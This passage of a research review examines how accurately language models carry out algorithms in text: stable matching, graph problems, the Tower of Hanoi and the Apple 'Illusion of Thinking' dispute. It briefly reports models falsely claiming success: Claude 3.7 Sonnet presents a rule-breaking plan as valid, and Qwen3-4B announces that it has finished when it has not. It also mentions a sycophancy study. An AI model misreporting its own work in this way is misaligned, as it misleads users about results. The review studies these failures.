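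Applying the rule also requires an estimate of $q$, which the rule doesn't provide. If the weaker model in the table estimates its chance of success at 95%, it will attempt the sort at every threshold shown and lose an average of 4.4 points at the highest one. Penalties lower an overconfident model's score, but they change its behaviour only if it can learn to predict its own mistakes. Kalai and colleagues note that access to search or other tools doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test without penalties still rewards a guess when the search fails.

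### A missed swap and a missing birthday

Suppose a model that is sorting a list step by step fails to swap a 3 and a 2. A single pass can easily compare two small numbers, so the TC0 limit does not explain the mistake. That limit would matter if the model had to name the final order of the cups after a thousand swaps without writing anything down. The positive theorem about chains of thought implies that, under its assumptions, some transformer would carry out every step of the sort correctly. The missed swap therefore comes from what training produced or from the random choice of tokens, not from a proven limit of the architecture.

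The bounds based on facts that appear only once apply to arbitrary facts, such as the missing birthday, but not to the swap, where a rule determines the right step. The more general reduction formally covers both cases, but its lower bound on errors is close to zero when valid and invalid steps are easy to tell apart. A model that gives the wrong token a probability of 0.001 at each step will err about once in a thousand steps, and none of these theorems rules out making that probability much smaller with further training.

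The answering threshold applies equally to both, since it depends only on the chance of being right, but a model could estimate that chance more easily for a birthday than for the sort of 40 numbers. If it doesn't know the birthday, its probabilities are spread over many dates, so the uncertainty is visible in a single prediction. In the sort, every step may have a probability of 99.9%, and one has to multiply across all 780 comparisons to find the 46% chance of success.

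## Benchmarks of classical algorithms on growing inputs

The theorems do not establish how often a trained model makes mistakes when it carries out a procedure in writing. To measure this, researchers take a textbook problem with a known algorithm, generate instances of increasing size, and have a program check the final answers.

### Matching three applicants with three employers

One such problem comes from economics. Equal numbers of applicants and employers rank each other, and each employer has one job to fill. A blocking pair is an applicant and an employer who would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair. Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, always finds a stable matching:

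1. A free applicant proposes to the highest-ranked employer that they have not yet asked.
2. The employer accepts provisionally if it has nobody yet, or if it prefers the newcomer to the applicant it is holding, who then becomes free again. Otherwise it rejects the newcomer.
3. This repeats until no applicant is free.

Suppose applicants A and C rank the employers in the order X, Y, Z, while B ranks them Y, X, Z. Employer X ranks the applicants B, C, A, and employer Y ranks them A, B, C. Z's ranking does not matter, because every applicant ranks Z last.

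| Proposal | Decision | X holds | Y holds | Z holds | Free afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | X accepts | A | – | – | B, C |
| B to Y | Y accepts | A | B | – | C |
| C to X | X prefers C and releases A | C | B | – | A |
| A to Y | Y prefers A and releases B | C | A | – | B |
| B to X | X prefers B and releases C | B | A | – | C |
| C to Y | Y keeps A | B | A | – | C |
| C to Z | Z accepts | B | A | C | nobody |

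To run this by hand, a person must remember whom each employer holds, who is free and how far down their list each applicant has got, and must look up the right ranking at every step. A mistake may not be obvious from the result. If someone misreads X's ranking at the third proposal, X wrongly keeps A and rejects C. C then proposes to Y, which prefers B, and then to Z. The run ends after five proposals with A at X, B at Y and C at Z. Everyone has a partner, but C and X form a blocking pair.

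Three applicants need at most seven proposals. Once an employer has received a proposal, it always holds an applicant, so the run ends as soon as the last employer gets its first proposal. Each of the other $n-1$ employers can receive at most $n$ proposals, so the maximum is $n(n-1)+1$.

With random rankings, the run is usually much shorter. Each proposal goes to a random employer among those the applicant has not yet proposed to, and the run ends once every employer has received a proposal. If employers were instead drawn at random with repeats allowed, it would take $n(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n)$ draws on average to reach all $n$ of them. Deferred acceptance needs no more proposals than that on average, because no applicant proposes to the same employer twice.

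| Agents on each side | Names in all the rankings | Average proposals with random rankings (upper bound) | Proposals in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 200 | 29 | 91 |
| 20 | 800 | 72 | 381 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 225 | 2,451 |

### From multiplication to graphs with 160 nodes

In an early study, *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4 on multiplying numbers with more and more digits, logic puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem, and found that accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. They suggested that the models matched pieces of computations they had seen in training instead of applying a general procedure. *CLRS-Text* (2024), by Larisa Markeeva and colleagues, turned algorithms from a standard textbook into text. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, cite it as evidence that fine-tuning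 can make a model with only 2 billion parameters much better at executing textbook algorithms.

Both studies came before reasoning models, as did many early benchmarks on graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges). *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier graph benchmarks, none of which used graphs with more than 50 nodes or evaluated reasoning models. Graphs of that size are now too easy for some models. On the paper's own benchmark, the large open model Qwen3-235B-Thinking got 97% of the problems with 31 to 50 nodes right by majority vote over several sampled answers. The benchmark therefore goes up to 160 nodes, with 2,700 problems on pieces of real networks such as airline routes and city streets.

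A fixed set of problems can also leak into training data, so a model may have seen the answers. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating new instances of 44 tasks, each with at least $10^{15}$ possible instances. A solver finds all the correct answers beforehand, so a model gets credit for any valid solution. *BeyondBench* tests 101 models on tasks ranging from arithmetic and sorting to Sudoku.

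### How quickly accuracy falls

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* tested seven models on 300 markets, with 10, 20 or 50 agents on each side. In half of the markets, all the rankings were random. In the other half, everyone on one side had the same ranking, which leaves only one stable matching and allows a shorter method. If all the employers rank the applicants the same way, for example, the method goes through the applicants in that order and assigns each their favourite employer among those still free. Fifty applicants then need 50 assignments, none of which has to change. The table gives the percentage of stable matchings from four of the reasoning models, with each figure based on 50 markets.

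| Model | Random, 10 | Random, 20 | Random, 50 | Shared ranking, 10 | Shared ranking, 20 | Shared ranking, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 90 | 8 | 98 | 88 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 42 | 0 | 98 | 86 | 54 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 68 | 0 | 96 | 80 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 76 | 14 | 0 | 90 | 34 | 0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not a reasoning model, solved 6% to 8% of the smallest markets and none of the others.

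Three sizes are too few to show the shape of the decline, but they suggest that each step becomes less reliable as the market grows. If Gemini 2.5 Pro ran deferred acceptance on the random markets with 20 agents a side, at about 72 proposals each, its score of 90% would correspond to an error on roughly 0.15% of proposals. At that rate, it would solve about 72% of the markets with 50 agents a side, at 225 proposals each. It solved 8%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1.1% per proposal. This calculation is rough, partly because a model may not make every proposal explicitly.

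Newer models show a similar decline. In a 2026 study of indeterminate preferences, Hosseini and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model gpt-oss-120b on markets that included some that always have a solution. Accuracy fell rapidly as the markets grew, although it declined less on problems with a well-known algorithm.

The decline looks more gradual on graphs. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as solved under pass@k if any of $k$ sampled answers is right, and under cons@k if the most common answer is right.

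| Model | Nodes | cons@k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31–50 | 63% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51–80 | 27% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81–120 | 45% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 121–160 | 36% | 50% |

The Qwen3-8B scores in the first row may be a copying error. The paper's table lists the same scores for Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, and its text attributes the 87% to the larger model. For Qwen3-32B, pass@k falls from 87% at 31–50 nodes to 59% at 81–120 and 47% at 121–160.

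These scores are averages over nine tasks, so they can decline smoothly even if accuracy on each task drops suddenly at a different size. One task is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all the nodes. At 81–120 nodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's majority answer was right on only 3.3% of these problems, compared with 80% on the task of finding the three mutually connected nodes with the highest total weight.

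Srivastava and colleagues report that as inputs grew, accuracy fell steadily on arithmetic and sorting but suddenly on Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids. A 9×9 grid has about five times as many cells, so those two figures alone don't show whether the decline was sudden or just steep. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, the accuracy of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS instead rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues.

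### Wrong method, misread input or faulty step

A model can give a wrong final answer because it chose an unsuitable algorithm, misread the input or made a mistake in a step. The score alone does not distinguish these causes, but experiments in some of the studies help to do so.

Choosing the wrong algorithm seems to be the least common problem. The standard prompt in the 2025 matching study did not name deferred acceptance, but all seven models mentioned it. When Hosseini and colleagues added the algorithm's steps to the prompt, only one combination of model, market size and ranking type showed a statistically significant improvement. DeepSeek-70B went from 72% to 94% on the smallest markets with a shared ranking.

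Zhang and colleagues had o3-mini label the errors in responses with wrong final answers, and three postgraduates checked a sample of the labels. On problems that call for a search through the graph, 35.3% of Qwen3-32B's errors were mistakes in executing the algorithm and 5.5% were a wrong choice of algorithm. On problems that suit a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking option at each step, the figures were 48.6% and 5.7%. The most frequent execution errors were omissions and failures to update the state correctly. In deferred acceptance, failing to record that A became free when X accepted C would be such an error. On both types of problem, more than 21% of the errors came from recalling the graph incorrectly, for example by using an edge that does not exist.

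Errors of this last type may depend on the length of the text as well as the number of steps. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues lengthened only the node names in graphs of 80 nodes and 200 edges. This increased the average prompt from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens without changing the steps the algorithm needs. When the task was to find the heaviest triangle of connected nodes, pass@k fell from 100% to 22% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 68% to 10% for gpt-oss-120b. Longer input alone can therefore cause most of a decline, so benchmarks that increase input length and computation together overstate the effect of additional steps.

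Models are much better at looking up a single fact in a long input than at using many such facts in sequence. In the 2025 matching study, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 99.67% of 900 separate questions about the rankings. Some questions were about whether an agent would accept a particular proposal, the decision that deferred acceptance requires at each step. The models in the 2026 study made essentially no errors on answerable questions about single rankings with up to 100 alternatives, but began to fail at 200. Even rare errors add up over a long run, during which the model must also keep its own record of the current state.

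Models also cannot reliably repair a nearly correct answer. Hosseini and colleagues gave them matchings that contained a single blocking pair and asked for a stable one. With 50 agents on each side, such a pair involves 2% of the agents. The valid matchings the models returned were on average much worse than the originals, with 14.8% of agents in at least one blocking pair for DeepSeek-R1, 21.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.8% for o3-mini. Repair is difficult because matching the two agents of a blocking pair leaves their old partners free and can create new blocking pairs.

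The graph study is more critical of models' checks of their own reasoning. It found that in most cases fewer than 30% of these checks identified an earlier error, and it describes the rest as largely ineffective. This seems too harsh, since a check also finds no error when there is none. A fairer measure would be the share of errors that the checks caught. Srivastava and colleagues found that on a 127-move Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models typically failed at move 89 and other models at move 23. They also report an "error introduction rate" of 87.6% for reasoning models' attempts to correct themselves.

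### What changes when models get help

GPT-5 scored 71.68% on the ten tasks of BeyondBench's hard suite when it had access to a calculator, code execution and web search. It scored 67.2% with code execution alone and 50.3% without tools. BeyondBench describes GPT-5 as about 12 points ahead of the best open model, gpt-oss-120b, which scored 59.41%. But the paper does not mark the open model's score as using tools, and without them GPT-5 would be about 9 points behind. Tools helped GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, even more, raising its score from 22.3% to 69.8%. The scores with tools are therefore a poor measure of how well these models carry out algorithms in text.

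Code made an even bigger difference on graphs. The table shows how often the majority answer to the minimum spanning tree problem was right on graphs with 81 to 120 nodes.

| Model | In text | With code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% |

All three models can evidently write a correct program for the problem, so ignorance of the algorithm probably doesn't explain their failures when they work in text. This is consistent with the error labels, which class most mistakes as failures of execution or memory.

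Better prompts have had mixed results. Hosseini and colleagues added either a full worked run of deferred acceptance or three solved examples to the prompts of their four weaker models, but neither helped significantly. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, report a much larger gain from a system in which one agent carries out the steps, a second checks them against the rules, and a third decides when to go back. Average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 93.8% on 86 algorithmic tasks, and from 8.9% to 92.4% on simulating a Turing machine. The system uses reinforcement learning as well as prompting, but they attribute most of the gain to the repeated checking. This is plausible, because a checker can catch a faulty step before later steps build on it, whereas a description of the algorithm gives a model little new information.

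Hosseini and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B on 10,000 matching problems with program-generated traces of the deferred acceptance algorithm. Its accuracy rose from 83% to 100% with 10 agents on each side and from 24% to 100% with 20, but stayed at 0% with 50. They conclude that handling larger inputs needs other methods. However, they limited training sequences to 10,000 tokens. The rankings for 50 agents on each side contain 5,000 names, which would fill that limit at two or more tokens per name, so the model may never have seen a complete example of that size. The result therefore doesn't show that training on complete long runs would fail.

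### Typical instances, mixed tasks and newer models

Random instances can be much easier or harder than those that arise in practice. The random markets with 50 agents a side need at most 225 proposals on average, while the worst case needs 2,451, so a model that did well on the random markets could still fail on less favourable rankings. In the matching study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on one type of ranking and 54% on the other at the same size. Real rankings probably lie between the two types, since employers tend to agree partly about applicants. Graphs from real networks are less artificial, but those in the 2026 benchmark are sparse. The largest have about 139 nodes and 408 edges on average, which is 4% of the possible edges. Dense graphs of the same size would have far more edges to read and keep track of.

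The hard suite of BeyondBench combines tasks that test different abilities. The paper describes the whole suite as NP-complete, a class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in all cases. General Sudoku and graph colouring do belong to this class. But the suite also includes choosing the order for multiplying a chain of matrices that needs the fewest operations, and a textbook algorithm does this quickly. A model that gets the matrix problem wrong may have failed to execute the algorithm, whereas one that gets a Sudoku wrong may have failed to find the solution among many possibilities, so an average over both tasks doesn't measure either ability.

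Token limits can also make an instance look harder than it is. BeyondBench reduces the size of a problem if the expected response would exceed 85% of a model's output limit. But at least for the Tower of Hanoi, the published estimate of response length leaves out a reasoning model's thinking tokens, so some responses may still have hit the limit.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Reasoning models have clearly overtaken the older scores on small instances. In markets with 10 agents a side, for example, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved fewer than 10% of instances, while o3-mini solved nearly all. For larger instances, the published scores reflect what 2025 models could do without tools. None of these studies tested a frontier model from the middle or end of 2026, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8% on random markets with 50 agents may not be the current limit.

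## The dispute over puzzles and the collapse of accuracy

Accuracy falls as problems get larger, but researchers disagree about whether this shows a limit of the models or a fault in the tests. The best-known dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models once a puzzle exceeds a certain size. Critics replied that some answers were too long to write out and some puzzles had no solution.

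### The Apple experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles because they could increase the size without changing the rules, and because a simulator could check every move. They chose four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one.
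- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty space and have to change sides. A checker may only slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks and may move only the top block of a stack.

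The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move $n$ disks, a player moves the upper $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks take $2^n - 1$ moves.

The reasoning models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings. Shojaee and colleagues also ran Claude without thinking and DeepSeek-V3, the counterpart of R1 that does not reason at length. They analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per response, and allowed no tools. An attempt failed if it included any illegal move, but a solution did not have to be the shortest.

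The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero, even when they were given equal numbers of tokens.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ moves | decline at 7 to 8 disks, near zero from 8 or 9 (255 or 511 moves) |
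| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | about 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | grows roughly in line with $n$ | about 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | grows roughly in line with $n$ | about 30 blocks |

The puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed varied by model. The number of moves doesn't determine difficulty across puzzles, since models could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

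Two further findings made the paper controversial. First, the models' reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though most responses were well below the token limit. The drop in length was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Second, accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping contained pseudocode for a solution.

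The second finding is less clear than it looks, because only the Tower of Hanoi experiment really tests whether a model can carry out steps that someone else has worked out. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm is recursive and determines every move, although a model has to keep track of the unfinished calls as well as the disks. The Checker Jumping algorithm is a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and undoes those that lead to a dead end. A model following it faithfully might have to try many more moves than the 24 in the solution.

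### Whether the answers fitted

The main published objection is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen argues that models can identify the pattern that solves the Tower of Hanoi but deliberately stop before writing out every move. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model ended its list early with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A grader that expects every move counts such a response as a failure.

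A complete answer needs about ten tokens per move, the figure Lawsen uses. The last column shows how many times the list of moves fits into 64,000 tokens, since a model may write the list out while reasoning as well as in its answer.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | Complete lists in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
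| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0 |

So no model could have listed the moves for 13 disks within 64,000 tokens, or for 14 within 100,000, the other limit Lawsen considers. The objection is right for puzzles of that size, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from their revised paper. But accuracy collapsed at eight or nine disks, where the answer takes up a small part of the allowed tokens.

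The first version of the comment calculated a much tighter limit because it assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again after each step, so the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, seven disks would take about 81,000 tokens, and the limit would fall just where accuracy began to drop. Readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list. The revised comment corrects the calculation and concedes that most models' accuracy collapsed "well before these theoretical limits". It now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

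Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first illegal move comes long before the end of the list. With eight disks, it typically came at around move 40 or 50 out of 255, and with ten disks, within about the first 100 of 1,023. This is a strong reply, because a tendency to keep answers short could explain why a list stops early, but not why it contains an illegal move in the middle. The tendency might still contribute indirectly, if a model cuts its reasoning short and then makes more mistakes in the moves.

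Srivastava and colleagues reproduce a failure that illustrates the same point in Qwen3-4B, a small model that did not use long reasoning. Given seven disks to move, it put a large disk on a smaller one at move 23 and continued with invalid moves. At move 63, where a solution for six disks would end, it falsely announced that all the disks had arrived. The response was short, so the length limit did not cause the failure.

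Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the effect of output length directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. A second version, in which two copies of the model took turns, did worse and began to struggle at four disks. The copies made mostly legal moves but moved disks back and forth without finishing.

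Shojaee and colleagues interpret the shorter reasoning near the collapse as a limit on how well reasoning scales. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who found a similar drop in tokens per request, interpret it as an implicit recognition that the task is out of reach. Token counts alone are not enough to decide between these interpretations, since a model may also write less because it settled early on a wrong solution. Even if the model writes less because it internally estimates that it will fail, it is not abstaining in any useful sense, because the user still receives a list of moves that looks like an answer.

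### Crossings that have no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is simpler and entirely correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, but puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with that boat. Every response to those puzzles scored zero.

A grader that accepts only lists of moves would mark "No solution exists" as wrong even when it is the right reply. Lawsen writes that the models received zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but does not say how many responses did so. The responses may just as well have contained made-up crossings. Later experiments deliberately include unsolvable puzzles to test whether models recognize that no solution exists or make up moves.

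Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs and argued that their conclusion stands because most models already failed with three pairs. They also printed part of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning about two pairs. The model repeatedly rejected legal positions because it failed to account for the actor's own agent being on the same bank. It then missed a real violation at its third move, wrote "Perfect!", and presented the plan as meeting all the requirements. The prompt's example of the answer format is a valid solution for two pairs, so the model could have copied it.

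This is good evidence about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not about reasoning models in general. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble getting two or three pairs across in a boat for two. It had the most trouble with four and five pairs in a boat for three. Yet it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves.

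The last result is not very impressive, because a simple routine solves the puzzle when the boat holds four. Two pairs cross together and one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no position is unsafe, and repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 moves. With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such routine, and a plan has to avoid many unsafe positions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the peak at five pairs partly by saying that larger groups in the same boat have more solutions, but by their own criterion these groups have none. Their main conclusion, that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty, does not depend on this explanation.

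Blocks World has a milder problem of the same kind. The prompt calls for the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find in general, but the simulator accepts any valid sequence. Lawsen points out that a model that follows the instructions may spend its effort on a harder problem than the one it is graded on.

### Small errors or a breakdown in reasoning

A small, constant chance of error at each move can make accuracy collapse as puzzles get larger, so a sudden collapse doesn't prove that the model's ability breaks down at a certain size. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.5%, it completes 73% of the puzzles with six disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and less than 1% with ten.

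*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation most clearly. It always used ten disks and varied only how many of the opening moves a model had to write. It labelled the disks in random order so that a model could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted the paper's model, in which small random errors accumulate. The paper concludes that reasoning does not fail at any particular point.

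The Apple data suggest that the error rate per move also rises with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it solved 90% of these puzzles and kept the same error rate with ten disks, its first mistake would typically come around move 200. It actually came within about the first 100 moves, and with 12 disks it came before move 50. The estimate is rough, but the greater number of chances to fail in a longer solution probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

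Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the collapse comes from the randomness with which the software picks each token. They reran DeepSeek-R1, always taking the most probable token, and it collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine disks. Randomness is therefore not the main cause. But the experiment doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because a network can give a wrong token the highest probability.

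In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show that both kinds of error occur. They gave the models the strategy for each puzzle, this time with a direct rule for choosing the next checker move, and asked for one move and the resulting position per call. For the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was 8% or less at every step. Repeated votes can remove errors like these, because if independent samples are wrong 8% of the time, the majority of nine samples is wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

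In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few had error rates above 50%, and voting makes errors more likely at those steps. At an error rate of 60%, the majority of nine votes is wrong 73% of the time. At the difficult steps, the models usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when they wrote down the new position, so the board they wrote was one place too short or too long. Different models failed at different steps.

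Pushkin and Abbé therefore added a check. If several samples for the next move disagree, the model writes sequences of eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and a vote among these sequences decides the move. The table shows the percentage of Checker Jumping puzzles that GPT-5.2 solved at a low reasoning setting.

| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One call per move | With voting | With look-ahead as well |
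|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved almost all with 16. Consistent errors at one or two steps would produce this pattern, but a general limit on the length of reasoning would not. The look-ahead method solved puzzles more than ten times as long as those on which the accuracy of the models in Apple's study had collapsed, although the model, the prompt and the procedure had all changed. It used about 43.5 million tokens on average for a solution with 17 checkers of each colour, or roughly 135,000 per move.

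### Asking for a program instead

A model that struggles to write out thousands of moves might still be able to write a program that prints them. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a Lua function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did so with "very high accuracy" in fewer than 5,000 tokens, but Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics and gives no exact figure.

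For the Tower of Hanoi at least, models that fail to carry out the steps can still write code that solves the puzzle. This answers the charge that they don't understand it, at least in the sense of being able to state its solution. It also weakens an argument by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code.

Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi does not fix the models' failure to execute the algorithm themselves. The recursive program is the same few lines for 15 disks as for three, so it is no harder to write, and the models have very probably seen it many times in training. A computer then runs the program to produce the 32,767 moves. This is clearly the better method for someone who only needs the result. Shojaee and colleagues forbade tools because they wanted to test the reasoning itself,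 and they compare this to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it.

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Lawsen found that models can write the algorithm, and Shojaee and colleagues found that accuracy still collapses when models are given it. Both results imply that the models fail for some reason other than not knowing the procedure. The two sides mainly disagree about whether failing to carry out the procedure counts as a failure of reasoning. Whatever the failure is called, a user who asks for the moves gets a wrong list.

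### More reasoning and newer models

The models Apple tested date from early 2025, and later results are mixed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. It reports that accuracy still drops sharply once puzzles reach a certain size, often by more than 50%, and that longer reasoning does not reliably help.

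Their interpretation goes further than the evidence. They expect the accuracy of genuine algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually, so they take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But they give a formula by which a fixed accuracy per step leads to a "sharp collapse" in the Tower of Hanoi. They define the threshold as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls most steeply, and every declining curve has such a point. Their results suggest that newer models still fail on large puzzles, but the shape of the curve doesn't show why.

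Raising the token limit can help show whether a model failed only because it ran out of tokens. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many items a model could handle before it failed. Sixteen reasoning models ran out of tokens at a limit of 8,192. With four times as many tokens, six gave wrong answers, eight ran out again, and two reached the end of the test without failing. DeepSeek-V3.1 handled 15 items without reasoning and at least 84 with reasoning and the larger limit. A score under a tight limit can therefore greatly understate what a model can do, but for six of the 16, the limit had hidden a failure that more tokens did not fix.

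*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest gains. The study tests whether models abandon right answers when a user objects. Before any objection, eight models answered logic puzzles and systems of linear equations with reasoning off. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, answered the same questions again with maximum reasoning. The logic puzzles give clues about, for example, which person owns which pet. For the "deep" puzzles, a solver had established that refuting a particular wrong answer takes between 4 and 16 clues. The table shows the share of right first answers.

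| Model | Task | Reasoning off | Maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | deep logic puzzles | 69.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | deep logic puzzles | 24.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | linear equations | 0% | 99.4% |

Of the tasks, solving linear equations is the closest to executing an algorithm. The systems had four, six or eight unknowns, and solving one with eight by standard elimination takes about 230 multiplications and divisions. GPT-5.6 Luna went from never solving these systems to almost always solving them, with the same network and the same questions. This fits the theorems about chains of thought.

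The percentages come from only 12 deep puzzles and 26 systems of equations, each of which every model answered 13 times. Some replies exceeded 64,000 tokens, nearly all of them from Claude Sonnet 5 and mostly on the largest puzzles and the systems with eight unknowns. Yang and colleagues treated these replies as unobserved. That is reasonable for a study of how models respond to pressure, but it overstates Claude Sonnet 5's reliability, because its 100% covers only the puzzles it finished.

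These gains do not directly contradict the Apple result. Shojaee and colleagues also found that reasoning helps on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the collapse they reported occurred on larger puzzles, where the models were already reasoning. To test for a collapse, Yang and colleagues would have had to keep reasoning at its maximum and add clues or unknowns until the models failed. Their puzzles also have short answers, which a model can check before responding, whereas a Tower of Hanoi solution can take hundreds of correct moves in a row.

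The later evidence rules out a fixed puzzle size beyond which language models cannot succeed. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", but the point of failure has moved whenever researchers changed the model or the procedure. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing with three pairs, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. GPT-5.2 failed Checker Jumping with 15 checkers of each colour under one procedure and solved it every time under another. A narrower claim still holds, that a particular model with a particular prompt and token limit goes from mostly right to mostly wrong over some range of sizes. This drop can occur at sizes whose solutions are far shorter than the token limit, and the length of the solution alone does not predict where it will occur.

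## Tests that score every step of a procedure

To measure execution alone, researchers put the whole procedure and all the data in the prompt, so the model only has to carry out the steps. In most of these experiments, a program checks each step as well as the result.

### The simplest model of accumulated error

If a model has a constant step accuracy $p$, it completes a run of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. This probability falls to one half at $n = \ln 0.5 / \ln p$, which is about 69 steps for $p = 0.99$ and 693 for $p = 0.999$. For a small error rate $e = 1 - p$, $\ln p$ is close to $-e$, so $n$ is about $0.69/e$, and cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the run about ten times as long. The title of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* refers to this effect, because going from 99% to 99.9% looks like a negligible gain on a test of single steps.

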